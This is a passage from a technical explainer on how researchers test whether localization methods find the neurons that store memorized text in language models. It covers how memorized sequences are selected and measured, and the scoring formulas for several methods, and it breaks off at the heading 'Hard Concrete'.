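# Testing whether localization methods find memorized sequences in language models

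## What a localization test has to show

Localization means finding the parts of a neural network that produce a particular behaviour, such as reproducing memorized text. A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from an enormous collection of text, and it later reproduces some passages word for word, including private contact details. A localization method scores each neuron or weight by its importance in reproducing one such passage, and researchers treat the highest-scoring ones as the place where the model stores it. If they are right, an operator could make a model forget a leaked address by switching off a few components, without retraining.

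Localization methods are hard to check because nobody knows in advance where a trained model stores a given text. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) ran five methods through two tests, in what they describe as the first systematic and direct comparison of its kind. They used models from the openly available GPT-2 and Pythia families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. That is small by 2026 standards, so their results may not hold for larger models.

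### A memorized sequence

Given the prefix "Pi is 3.14159", a language model may continue with the suffix "265358979". Chang and colleagues count a sequence as memorized when the model, given the prefix, reproduces the suffix nearly exactly by always choosing the most probable next token. The digits of pi are a harmless example. In GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, Chang and colleagues also found the signs of the zodiac in order, the opening of Genesis, wording from the MIT software licence and a journalist's email address.

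They distinguish memorization from knowledge. A model that has learned that Dublin is the capital of Ireland can express the fact in many wordings, but a memorized sequence is one particular string, and a paraphrase of it does not count. This distinction matters because nearly all the evidence on editing discussed below concerns facts.

### What it means to remove a neuron

GPT-2 and Pythia are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running state, a long vector of numbers that passes up through the stack.

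The feed-forward block takes in a vector x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix V:

h = σ(W x)

o = V h = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d

Here v_i is the i-th column of V and h_i is the i-th entry of h. The second line is the matrix product written as a sum, and each term of the sum is a neuron. A neuron has an activation h_i, which changes with the input, and an output vector v_i, which is fixed after training. Geva et al. (2022) introduced this reading and treat h_i as a coefficient that controls how much of the content stored in v_i goes into the output. GPT2-XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, a little over 300,000 in all.

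Removing neuron i means setting h_i to zero, which changes the block's output from o to o − h_i v_i. The computations in later layers also change because their input has changed. This is usually called zero ablation. Chang and colleagues call it dropout, which can mislead because dropout normally means switching off random neurons during training, while they switch off chosen neurons in a trained model.

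This scheme does not include attention. Chang and colleagues followed earlier work in assuming that a transformer stores memorized content in its feed-forward blocks, and they list this assumption among their limitations. It has some independent support. In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons behind memorized personal data in two small GPT-Neo models and found a much higher share of them in the feed-forward blocks than in the attention components.

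### Two requirements

A localization test checks whether a small set of neurons or weights is responsible for one memorized sequence. The tester fixes the size of the set beforehand, usually as a percentage of the neurons in each layer. At 0.5%, a method can pick 32 neurons per layer in GPT2-XL.

"Responsible" is harder to define. The table that turns tokens into vectors is necessary for reproducing the digits of pi, but deleting it would also stop the model from doing anything else. Chang and colleagues leave such components out for that reason. So a test has to show both that removing the set stops the model from reproducing the sequence and that it affects little else. Both checks are needed because deleting the whole model would pass the first and deleting nothing would pass the second.

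Chen and colleagues measured how switching off neurons affects both memorized personal data and other text. They trained a mask over the neurons of GPT-Neo, rewarding it for making the model fail on personal data and penalizing it for harm to other text. On a collection of European court cases, they had to switch off about 3.5% of neurons to bring accuracy on the personal data close to zero. Accuracy on general text began to fall once the share passed 2%, so they switched off a smaller share as a compromise. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, their accuracy measure fell from 63.3% to 20.0% on memorized personal data and from 80.0% to 74.7% on other text. They describe this as preserving the model's general ability, which understates a five-point loss. The neurons they found were also specific to a category of data, such as dates or names, which is a weaker result than finding neurons specific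 to one sequence.

Damage of this kind, a failure on the second requirement, may come from a bad localization method or from the model itself. Two pieces of knowledge may share parts of the model, in which case no choice of neurons would separate them cleanly. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on Wikipedia so that biology was separated from everything else to different degrees, then applied three standard unlearning methods (procedures that retrain a model to forget chosen material). For the same amount of forgotten biology, the most separated models lost roughly four times less performance on the remaining text under two of the methods, and 1.3 times less under the third.

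### Why a successful edit proves little

Researchers used to support a localization claim by editing the model. They changed the weights or activations in a layer or some neurons that seemed to hold a fact, and when the model's answer changed, they took that as confirmation of the location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this doesn't show whether edits work better where the localization signal is stronger, or whether the same edit would have worked elsewhere.

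They tested it on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 652 facts that the model completed correctly. For each fact they ran a localization method called Causal Tracing. For example, given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens that name the Space Needle lowers the probability to 0.001. Causal Tracing then copies the internal states of a few neighbouring layers from the original run into the noisy run and measures how much of the probability returns. The method counts layers that restore a lot of it as carrying the fact.

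They then edited the model with ROME, which makes a small, targeted change to the V matrix of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Edits did not work better in the layers that tracing pointed to, though they should have if the facts were stored there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

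ROME's average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer but the last, which leaves very little variation for tracing to predict. The choice of layer probably predicts success so well because the last layer is different. These scores make the result somewhat weaker evidence against Causal Tracing than it first appears. But a successful edit still can't show where a fact is stored, because edits succeed at almost every layer. Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the task closer in design to tracing, and one closer to deletion, in which they lowered the probability of the true answer. Across these variants and four editing methods, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points of explained variance beyond the choice of layer.

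Their guess is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They do not conclude that Causal Tracing is wrong, because they see where a model carries information and where one can best intervene to change its output as different questions. They also caution that they tested only short English factual prompts and models no larger than GPT-J. Wang and Veitch (2024), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, challenged the same inference in a different way. They developed a method for finding the best possible edit at a given location and used it to construct a case where the evidence from editing looks strong but the localization is plainly wrong.

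Hase and colleagues had no ground truth, so one could still object that tracing had pointed to the wrong layers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) supplied that ground truth in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They used two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about fictional authors, a tenth of which the model was to forget.

Their first experiment used each of three localization methods, one of them from Chang and colleagues' comparison, to select 10% of the model's output vectors. Unlearning could then change only those vectors. In both models, a random 10% gave a better balance between forgetting the target and keeping the rest than any of the three methods' selections.

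In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues controlled where the knowledge was stored, so a bad choice of region by the localization methods could not explain the result. They first trained a model on the material to keep. They then froze everything except a random 10% of the output vectors and trained the model on the material to forget. They ran unlearning twice, once restricted to those vectors and once restricted to a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, the difference between the two regions was never close to statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). On their main summary score, which runs from 0 to 1, the average gap was between 0.004 and 0.018. In this experiment, then, the success of unlearning did not show whether it had been applied to the right region.

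Five random seeds per condition cannot rule out a small real advantage. A tenth of the output vectors also gives an optimizer a lot of freedom. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that planting knowledge in a frozen model is an artificial way to store it.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) partly agree with Hase and colleagues. Working with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, they found that edits placed by methods such as Causal Tracing, which judge a component by its effect on the output, often did no better than edits to the entire model. But they also located the layers that look a fact up, as distinct from the later ones that turn it into an answer. To find these layers for a set of 1,567 athletes and their sports, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport off the model's internal state at each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. Edits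 confined to the feed-forward blocks of those layers held up better when the question was asked as multiple choice, and when the researchers retrained the model on half of the edited facts and checked whether the other half returned.

Both findings can be true, because the two studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues measured how much a model loses elsewhere for a given amount of forgetting, while Guo and colleagues mostly measured whether the old answer can be recovered. The locations also differ. Lee and colleagues used randomly scattered vectors, and Guo and colleagues used whole layers with an identified function. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) planted synthetic personal data in known weights and, like Guo and colleagues, found that unlearning at the true location resists attempts to recover the data. Location may well matter for how long an edit lasts,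 but a change in the model's answer after an edit is still very weak evidence about where the answer was.

Chang and colleagues therefore test by ablation. Gradient-based editing can adjust thousands of numbers until the output is as desired, often even from a poor starting place. Zero ablation can only remove terms from a sum, so if removing 32 terms per layer destroys one sequence and spares the others, the choice of terms must explain the result.

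### Where the methods came from

The methods under test come from research on neurons that hold facts and from network pruning. Dai and colleagues (2022) looked for "knowledge neurons", small sets of feed-forward neurons tied to a single fact, and could raise the probability of "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is" by amplifying them. Wu and colleagues (2023) used the same scoring technique to find "privacy neurons" and erase private data from BERT, an older language model, after training it further on Enron emails. Network pruning shrinks a model by finding a small subnetwork that still performs a task well. Chang and colleagues adapted two pruning methods by changing the task to reproducing one memorized sequence.

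### The steps of a test

Put in order, a test of a localization method runs as follows.

1. Collect sequences that the model demonstrably reproduces, and set a few aside for tuning the method's settings.
2. Fix the neuron budget. Run the method on one sequence at a time, and take the neurons with the highest attribution scores.
3. Check the method where the answer is known, by training a new text into chosen neurons and counting how many of them the method finds. Comparing it with a second localization method will not do, because that measures only whether the two agree.
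4. Return to the sequences that the model memorized in its ordinary training. Zero-ablate the chosen neurons and measure how much of the target suffix the model still gets right.
5. With the same neurons still off, measure the collateral damage to the other memorized sequences and to ordinary text.
6. Repeat the ablation with a random set of the same size. Any network loses something when parts of it go missing, and only the loss beyond the random set's counts in the method's favour.

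## Choosing the memorized sequences and measuring reproduction

The first step of a test is to collect texts that the model reproduces. A text with a single wrong token can count as reproduced under one measure but not under another.

### Three measures of reproduction

Suffix accuracy is the share of suffix tokens that the model predicts correctly when it reads the true preceding tokens. For a prefix p and a suffix of T tokens s₁, …, s_T:

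ŝ_t = the token w with the highest probability P(w | p, s₁, …, s_{t−1})

suffix accuracy = (number of positions t where ŝ_t = s_t) / T

A wrong prediction does not affect later ones because the tester always feeds the model the true preceding tokens (teacher forcing). If the model predicts the tenth token incorrectly, it still receives the true tenth token before predicting the eleventh.

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Chang and colleagues added it because one token often holds several characters. If "159" is a single token in the digits of pi, predicting "158" lowers suffix accuracy as much as predicting an unrelated word, even though "158" is only one character off.

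The strictest of the three is 32-extractability, which *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) uses to define a memorized text. The model gets the first 32 tokens of a text and generates the next 32, picking the most probable token each time and continuing from its own output. The text is 32-extractable if all 32 generated tokens match the original. Biderman and colleagues (2023) compiled a list of the texts that meet this standard for each Pythia model, and later studies draw on it.

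Suppose that under teacher forcing a model correctly predicts every token of a 48-token suffix except token 10. Its suffix accuracy is 47/48, or 97.9%, but exact extraction fails because in free generation the model writes the wrong tenth token and continues from it. After a small slip, such as a variant spelling, it may return to the original wording and differ by only a few characters. If the slip changes the meaning, all 38 remaining tokens may differ, which is about 130 characters at the average token length in Chang and colleagues' Pythia texts. An error at token 40 instead would give the same suffix accuracy, but the text would still be 32-extractable because that measure covers only the first 32 tokens. Suffix accuracy determines how much of the suffix free generation reproduces only when it is perfect, because the model then receives the same input at every step as it does under teacher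 forcing and so reproduces the whole suffix.

If ablating some neurons flips one early token in each of 100 memorized texts, the number of extractable texts falls from 100 to zero, while average suffix accuracy falls by about two points. A study that reports only the number of extractable texts can therefore make a small disturbance look like complete forgetting.

Suffix accuracy can be well above zero even on text that a model has not memorized. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters through training. By step 10,000, it predicted more than 80% of the tokens in texts it would end up memorizing, almost double the share in comparison texts it never memorized. Accuracy on ordinary text was therefore somewhere above 40%, and accuracy on a completely forgotten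 sequence should fall to roughly the same level.

Strict extractability is also fragile. Eichin and colleagues took their memorized texts from the published Pythia list, and for around 10–20% of them, across model sizes, they could not confirm that the model reproduced the 32 tokens, though only a small fraction of tokens differed. They think the likely cause is small numerical differences in hardware and software, which can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, and they question whether exact extraction is a robust definition of memorization. A tester who used such a list without checking it, and then counted extractable texts after ablation, would wrongly attribute these 10–20% of failures to the ablation. Running the unablated model first, on the same machine and at the same numerical precision, avoids this error.

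### How Chang and colleagues collected their texts

The Pythia models suit this work because EleutherAI, the group that trained them, publicly released the exact training batches in order. The batches come from the Pile, a large collection of English text. Chang and colleagues drew 102,400 training sequences at random from the deduplicated version of the Pile. They used the first 32 tokens of each sequence as the prefix and the next 48 as the suffix, then filtered the sequences in four steps.

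1. They discarded every text with a suffix accuracy below 0.9. With 48 tokens, this allows at most four errors.
2. They let the model generate the suffix freely and discarded the text if the output was more than 20 characters from the true suffix by Levenshtein distance. The suffixes they kept average 160 to 167 characters, so the tolerance is about an eighth of the length.
3. They discarded texts with fewer than 16 distinct tokens in the suffix, which removes rows of dashes and other repetition.
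4. They removed near-duplicates by comparing the sets of 5-grams (runs of five consecutive tokens) in each pair of texts. The Jaccard index is the number of 5-grams the two share divided by the number that occur in either. Two 80-token texts that differ in one token near the middle share 71 of 81, an index of 0.88. From each group of duplicates they kept the text with the smallest distance in step 2.

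The fourth step was necessary because many near-copies remained, even though the data and the models were already the deduplicated versions. Between 500 and 1,000 texts, less than 1% of the candidates, were left for each of the two Pythia models, which have 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They sampled 505 of these per model, used 5 to tune the localization methods' settings and tested on the other 500. Five is not many, since they found both of their pruning-based methods sensitive to those settings.

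The filters tolerate small errors, but the models made few. The smaller model had an average suffix accuracy of 98.8% and an average Levenshtein distance of 1.07 characters, and the larger had 99.7% and 0.20 characters. These distances compare the true suffix with the tokens predicted under teacher forcing, so they are not comparable with the 20-character limit in step 2, which applies to free generation. One text, a website's appeal for donations, has a suffix accuracy of 98%, or one wrong token in 48, so requiring exact reproduction would have excluded it.

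This procedure failed for GPT2-XL. OpenAI never released the model's training data, so Chang and colleagues filtered samples from the Pile, Common Crawl (a large archive of web pages) and Wikipedia, but found fewer than 10 memorized texts. They suspect that OpenAI had cleaned the data carefully. They then searched by hand for texts the model might know and collected 105, of which 31 came from earlier work by Carlini and colleagues (2021). The 105 texts include 40 quotations and poems, 11 ordered lists, 10 passages of legal terms, 9 pieces of code and 7 items of public contact information. They chose where to split each text into prefix and suffix by trial and error, so that the model would score well. They again set aside 5 texts for tuning.

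The GPT2-XL set consists mostly of famous passages, while the Pythia sets consist of texts found by random sampling, such as a science writer's biography, a publisher's sales notice and the welcome message of a Pokémon forum. Any difference in results between GPT2-XL and Pythia may therefore come from the texts as easily as from the models.

The collected texts also serve as the comparison texts for collateral damage. Chang and colleagues' deduplication removes shared wording but not shared subject matter or origin, so two poems by different authors count as unrelated even if the same web pages quote both. Chang and colleagues concede that whether to include related texts in the comparison is debatable and depends on the purpose of localization. To test general language modelling, they use a separate random sample of 2,048 Pile sequences of 128 tokens each, which does not overlap with the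 candidates. They have released the lists for all three models and the script that applies the filters to Pythia's data.

### Texts a model can guess

A model may produce the right suffix without having stored the text. If the prefix sets up a repeating pattern, or is code whose syntax leaves few options, a competent model can often complete a passage it has never seen. The neurons behind that completion do a general job such as copying, so removing them will also worsen the model's predictions on other texts. A localization method that correctly found those neurons will then look imprecise.

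Dentan and colleagues tried to separate the two cases using attention weights, which show how much each position draws on earlier ones. They recorded these weights for the extractable texts of three Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, then trained small image-recognition networks to sort the texts into categories from the attention patterns alone. If two categories involve different mechanisms, a network should be able to tell them apart.

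Of the 54 classification schemes they tried, the best had three classes: texts the model has not memorized, texts it guesses, and texts it remembers. A text counts as guessed when its suffix follows a simple pattern or overlaps heavily with its prefix. They set the overlap threshold at 0.5, which means the prefix constrains about half of the suffix. The scheme's lowest F1 score for any class (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) was 89.0, against 72.8 for the best four-class scheme. Three classes are easier to sort than four, but the gap remained after an adjustment for chance, at 83.6 against 63.7.

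Dentan and colleagues conclude that the models guess a significant proportion of extractable texts. The guessed texts depended most on attention in the lower layers, with a peak at layer 6 of 36 in the largest model, while the remembered texts depended most on the top layers. If that is right, localization methods will identify a different part of the model when the test set contains many guessed texts than when it contains none. A possible example is a 2024 study by Stoehr and colleagues, which linked memorization to one attention head in the lower layers of a small model. Code snippets made up 54% of the texts in that study, and Dentan and colleagues suspect that the head matters mainly for guessing. This explanation is uncertain because Eichin and colleagues filtered out code and still found that disabling one early attention head stopped most reproduction in Pythia models of up to 1 billion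 parameters.

Dentan and colleagues examined only attention, not the feed-forward blocks that contain the neurons under test here. They also inferred which layers matter from their classifiers, without removing anything from the model. Their results are a good reason to keep guessed texts separate, but they do not show where in the feed-forward blocks either kind of text is located.

Chang and colleagues' filters catch only some guessable texts. The rule about distinct tokens applies only to the suffix, so a suffix that repeats the prefix word for word can pass if its wording is varied enough. The ordered lists in the GPT2-XL set may also be poor examples of memorized text. The signs of the zodiac, for instance, appear in the same order in many documents, so a model that can recite them may have learned a fact about the world more than any particular string. Eichin and colleagues filtered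 more strictly, rejecting texts with repeated substrings, typical code characters, many capitals or more than five digits. Their filters work well for studying prose but would exclude most phone numbers, which are among the texts people most want a model to forget.

### Rare texts and much-copied texts

Some memorized texts, such as software licences, occur thousands of times in the training data, while others occur only a few times. Eichin and colleagues divided the texts that Pythia had memorized by how often the 32-token continuation occurs in the deduplicated Pile, using five copies as the threshold. They took 32 texts from each group, along with two groups of the same size that the model had not memorized.

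For each text, they compared the direction in weight space that would reduce the model's loss on the text with the direction in which training on the text actually moves the weights. The loss is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the true tokens. The cosine between the two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it was between 0.3 and 0.4 for much-copied texts, around 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for texts the model had not memorized.

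They made the same comparison with the updates from all the other training data. The cosine stayed near zero for rare texts, but for much-copied texts it turned negative from step 256 and kept falling, which means the rest of training was steadily undoing what the model had learned about them, mostly in the lowest layers. Eichin and colleagues infer that a much-copied text needs its copies because each new one restores what other data has undone, while a rare text happens to lie in directions that other data doesn't affect.

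If the pattern holds, an average over a mix of much-copied and rare texts may describe neither kind well, and the choice of comparison texts could affect the measured collateral damage. The updates from much-copied texts also pointed in similar directions to one another, mostly in the lower attention layers early in training. This suggests that these texts rely on some of the same parts of the model, so removing one may well harm the others more than it harms rare texts. Nobody has tested this with the neuron-scoring methods discussed here. The numbers are also rough, since they come from 32 texts per class and from updates that Eichin and colleagues simulated at saved checkpoints without the optimizer's original state.

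Dentan and colleagues doubt that rare memorized texts are a separate kind. Their two best classification schemes did not use the number of copies, and in an earlier scheme their networks misclassified rarely copied texts most often. They cite Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), who found that most texts that seem to be memorized from a few occurrences either have near-copies elsewhere in the data or follow a template. Eichin and colleagues counted exact copies of the continuation, so a "rare" text in their sample could have many slightly altered relatives. Still, the two results are compatible, because Dentan and colleagues looked at attention patterns in finished models, while Eichin and colleagues looked at how training changed all the weights. Two texts can differ in how the model learned them and still produce similar attention patterns afterwards.

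### Hubble: texts with a known history

With natural text, it is hard to know how many near-copies a model saw or whether it could have guessed the suffix. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of open models that removes much of this uncertainty. The eight core models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each combination of size and data amount has a standard model and a "perturbed" model, which was trained the same way except that the researchers inserted extra texts into its training data. Robin Jia co-authored both *Hubble* and the comparison by Chang and colleagues.

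The inserted texts include passages from books and Wikipedia, short biographies, chats, and questions from standard benchmarks. Wei and colleagues assigned each text at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with a coarser scale for the smaller collections. They first removed 7,540 training documents that matched the inserted texts, so that the counts would be accurate. Together, the insertions make up 0.08% of the smaller training corpus, and they did not reduce general performance.

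A tester can check directly for guessing by giving both versions of the model the same prefix. If the standard model also produces the suffix, the text was guessable and the tester can drop it. The biographies are useful for this check because some parts are more predictable than others. A person's name is partly guessable because the researchers drew names to fit the nationality, but each biography also contains a long random identifier that no model could guess.

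A model does not memorize every text in its training data. Wei and colleagues report that for Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies lowered the loss by a statistically significant amount, but a difference in exact continuation appeared only from 16 copies. A localization test needs texts that the model reproduces, so in practice it would mostly use those with 16 copies or more and include few of the rare texts that Eichin and colleagues and Dentan and colleagues disagree about. The copy count is also hard to interpret without the corpus size, because the same number of copies left a weaker trace in the models trained on 500 billion tokens.

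Memorization also depends on when the texts appear in training. In six further 1-billion-parameter models, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The model given the texts only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, while the one given them only in the last quarter memorized more than the regular perturbed model.

Hubble allows a stricter test of collateral damage than a set of assorted passages does. In a trial of unlearning methods, Wei and colleagues split the texts with 256 copies into one half to forget and one half to keep. Both halves come from the same source and have the same number of copies, so neither factor can explain damage to the half meant to be kept. All three methods they tried damaged that half. Wei and colleagues also propose Hubble for localization research but did not run a localization test.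 The models would not provide a known location for the inserted texts, because ordinary training spread the texts over whatever weights it happened to change.

### Matching the texts to the question

To compare a new method with Chang and colleagues' results, a tester should use the texts they released and the same models, after checking that the models still reproduce the texts. The natural Pile texts are also the right choice for testing whether a method works on what a model memorized in ordinary training, provided the tester removes guessable texts and reports results for rare and much-copied texts separately.

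Hubble is better for isolating one cause, such as the number of copies or the point in training at which they appeared. For privacy, the biographies or real contact details are more relevant than poems, and filtering out sequences that contain digits would be a mistake. To test whether a method can single out one text among similar ones, a tester needs to deliberately include related texts in the comparison set as well as unrelated ones, and report a separate figure for each. A pooled figure would depend mostly on how many of each the tester collected.

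Suffix accuracy is the most informative measure of forgetting for all these purposes, as long as it is reported with the score on comparable unmemorized text. Free generation has a more practical use, which is to show whether someone who types in the prefix would still get the text. One early wrong token can change that result even if the model still has nearly all of the sequence memorized.

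## How each method scores a neuron

Chang and colleagues compared five methods. Zero-Out, Activations and Integrated Gradients score neurons one by one, while Slimming and Hard Concrete train a mask over all of them together. Zero-Out and the two mask methods use the memorization loss, which measures how well the model reproduces the sequence.

### The memorization loss

For a prefix p and a suffix of T tokens s₁, …, s_T, Chang and colleagues define the memorization loss as

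ℓ = −(1/T) · [log P(s₁ | p) + log P(s₂ | p, s₁) + … + log P(s_T | p, s₁, …, s_{T−1})]

The loss is the average negative log-probability of the true suffix tokens. The tester feeds the model the true preceding tokens, as when measuring suffix accuracy. The loss is zero if the model gives every suffix token a probability of 1, and it has no upper limit.

The loss is a better basis for scores than suffix accuracy, which changes only when another token becomes more probable than the true one. Suppose a model gives each token of a 48-token suffix a probability of 0.95, so that the loss is 0.051. If removing a neuron lowers one token's probability to 0.6, that token is still the most probable, and suffix accuracy stays at 100%. The loss rises by about 0.01, which is enough to rank the neuron above one whose removal changes nothing. The loss also has a useful gradient, which is needed to train a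 mask.

A drawback of the loss is that one token can dominate it. If the probability of one of the 48 suffix tokens falls from 0.95 to one in a million, the loss rises by 0.29. If the probabilities of all 48 fall from 0.95 to 0.75, it rises by only 0.24. The loss therefore ranks a neuron that wipes out one token above a neuron that weakens the entire suffix.

### Zero-Out

Zero-Out removes one neuron, measures the loss, puts the neuron back and goes on to the next.

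score of neuron i = ℓ(model without neuron i) − ℓ(full model)

A high score means the suffix becomes less probable without the neuron. A score near zero means the probability barely changes, and a negative score means the neuron was making the suffix less likely. Of the five scores, this one is closest to the deletion test because both use zero ablation.

The deletion test, by contrast, removes many neurons together, about 1,500 in GPT2-XL at a budget of 0.5%. The effect of removing them together need not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Chang and colleagues concluded from their results that the effect of removing one neuron doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing many.

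Zero-Out is slow because each neuron needs its own run of the model. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, or 524,288 neurons. A single run covers all 48 suffix tokens, and Chang and colleagues processed many neurons in parallel to keep the graphics card 99% busy. Scoring one sequence still took about 8.5 hours, at about 17 neurons per second. Scoring 500 sequences would take 4,250 hours, or 177 days, on one card.

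The paper therefore has no Zero-Out results for Pythia-6.9B, only for its smaller models. Reusing the computation of the layers below each removed neuron could save about half the time, but 500 sequences would still take about three months.

### Activations

Activations is the cheapest method because it needs only one run of the model. Each neuron adds a vector h_i v_i of length |h_i| · ‖v_i‖ to its block's output, where ‖v_i‖ is the length of the neuron's output vector. The score is the average of this length over the T positions at which the model predicts a suffix token:

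score of neuron i = (1/T) · (|h_{i,1}| + … + |h_{i,T}|) · ‖v_i‖

Here h_{i,t} is the neuron's activation when the model is about to predict token s_t. The length of v_i matters because a neuron with a larger activation can add a shorter vector to the running state. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 1, while one with an activation of 0.5 and an output vector of length 4 adds one of length 2. The formula takes the absolute value because activations in GPT-2 and Pythia can be slightly negative.

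A high score means that the neuron adds a lot to the running state while the model reproduces the suffix. It doesn't show that the addition helps the model predict the correct token, because the formula leaves out that token's probability. Another neuron may cancel the addition, or the addition may point in a direction that has little effect on the next token. A neuron that is strongly active on almost any English text will score high on every sequence.

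### Integrated Gradients

The gradient of the correct token's probability with respect to a neuron's activation shows how much a small change in the activation would change the probability. This score works badly on memorized text because the model is already almost certain of the correct token. For a token with probability P, the probability's gradient with respect to the token's own raw output score is P(1 − P). That is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and 0.0099 when P is 0.99, so a neuron may show almost no gradient even though it made the model certain.

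Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up gradients along a path from zero activation to the real one. Let h_t be the vector of a layer's activations when the model is about to predict s_t, and let P(α h_t) be the probability of s_t after multiplying that vector by α. Then

IG_i(h_t) = h_{i,t} · ∫₀¹ [∂P/∂h_i at α h_t] dα

score of neuron i = (1/T) · (IG_i(h_1) + … + IG_i(h_T))

Chang and colleagues approximated the integral by averaging the gradients at 20 values of α, then multiplied the average by the real activation.

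By the chain rule, the derivative of P(α h_t) with respect to α is the sum of h_{i,t} · ∂P/∂h_i over all neurons in the layer. The exact scores of one layer at one position therefore add up to P(h_t) − P(0), the drop in probability when all the layer's activations at that position are set to zero. If the probability is 0.97 with these activations and 0.12 without them, the 16,384 scores in a Pythia-6.9B layer add up to 0.85. A neuron with a high score accounts for a large part of its layer's contribution to the probability of the correct tokens.

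*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai et al., 2021), which introduced this score for factual knowledge, defines it a little differently. Its formula moves one neuron from zero to its original value while the others stay as they are. Because only one quantity changes, integrating the derivative gives the total change, so the score as written equals the fall in the correct answer's probability when the neuron is switched off. This is Zero-Out with probability in place of loss, and two runs of the model would give the exact value without an integral. The formula that Chang and colleagues use changes the whole layer together, so the other neurons are partly off along most of the path. A neuron can then receive credit for an effect that other neurons would make up for if it were the only one switched off. Papers that report "integrated gradients" may therefore mean either score.

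Averaging probabilities also ranks neurons differently from averaging log-probabilities. In the earlier example, lowering one of the 48 tokens to near-zero probability reduces the average probability by 0.02, while lowering every token from 0.95 to 0.75 reduces it by 0.2. The neuron that weakens the whole suffix therefore has ten times the effect on average probability, but the memorization loss ranks the neuron that affects one token higher.

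Integrated Gradients and Activations score a neuron only at the position where the model predicts the next token, whereas zero ablation removes the neuron at every position, including those in the prefix. The first two methods can therefore give a low score to a neuron that is necessary for reproducing the suffix, if it acts while the model processes the prefix and attention carries its effect to later positions.

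For Pythia-6.9B, the formula requires a separate calculation for each of 48 tokens, 32 layers and 20 values of α, or 30,720 calculations. That is 17 times fewer than Zero-Out's 524,288, because one backward pass gives the gradients for every neuron in a layer. Each calculation takes longer than a plain run of the model, so the method is only about 12 times faster than Zero-Out, taking 43 minutes per sequence.

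Using more steps would approximate the integral more closely, but Chang and colleagues tried 20 to 300 steps and found no improvement. Approximation error is therefore probably not what limits the method. At 300 steps, a sequence would take almost 11 hours, longer than Zero-Out takes.

### Slimming

Slimming adapts a method that Zhuang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2017 for shrinking image-recognition networks. It gives each neuron a gate m_i between 0 and 1 that multiplies its activation, so the block's output becomes m₁h₁v₁ + m₂h₂v₂ + … + m_d h_d v_d. The model's own weights stay frozen, and training changes only the gates. It looks for the gates that minimize

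ℓ + λ · (sum of all gates)

The first term is the memorization loss of the masked model. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the sizes of the gates, weighted by λ. Chang and colleagues start every gate at 1, which leaves the model unchanged, and keep the gates between 0 and 1 throughout training. A neuron's score is the final value of its gate.

A high Slimming score means that closing the neuron's gate would raise the loss more than it would reduce the penalty. Slimming therefore finds neurons that are sufficient to reproduce the sequence when most of the others are off, whereas Zero-Out measures whether a neuron is necessary when all the others are on. A neuron can be sufficient without being necessary if the model has another way to produce the same suffix.

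The gates also depend on one another because they train together. This mattered when Chang and colleagues compared removing neurons from one layer with removing the same number across many layers. They could reuse existing scores for the three methods that score neurons separately, but they left out Slimming and Hard Concrete because they would have had to retrain the masks on each layer alone.

The L1 penalty pushes every open gate down with the same force, λ. A gate that doesn't affect the loss drifts to 0. A gate that does affect it stops where closing it slightly further would raise the loss as much as it lowers the penalty, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

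Fractional gates are a problem because the deletion test either keeps a neuron or removes it. In one GPT2-XL layer of 6,400 neurons, setting every gate to 0.1 gives the same penalty as opening 640 gates fully and closing the rest, since the gates sum to 640 in both cases. Only the second mask identifies a set of neurons. A gate of 0.4 is also ambiguous, because the neuron could matter little, or it could matter a great deal but need only 40% of its usual output. Ranking by gate value would put that important neuron below a minor one that needs its full output.

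*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) explains that an L1 penalty produces zeros by shrinking values, while an L0 penalty counts the nonzero values without shrinking them. The L0 penalty would be 6,400 for the mask with every gate at 0.1 and 640 for the other mask.

### Hard Concrete

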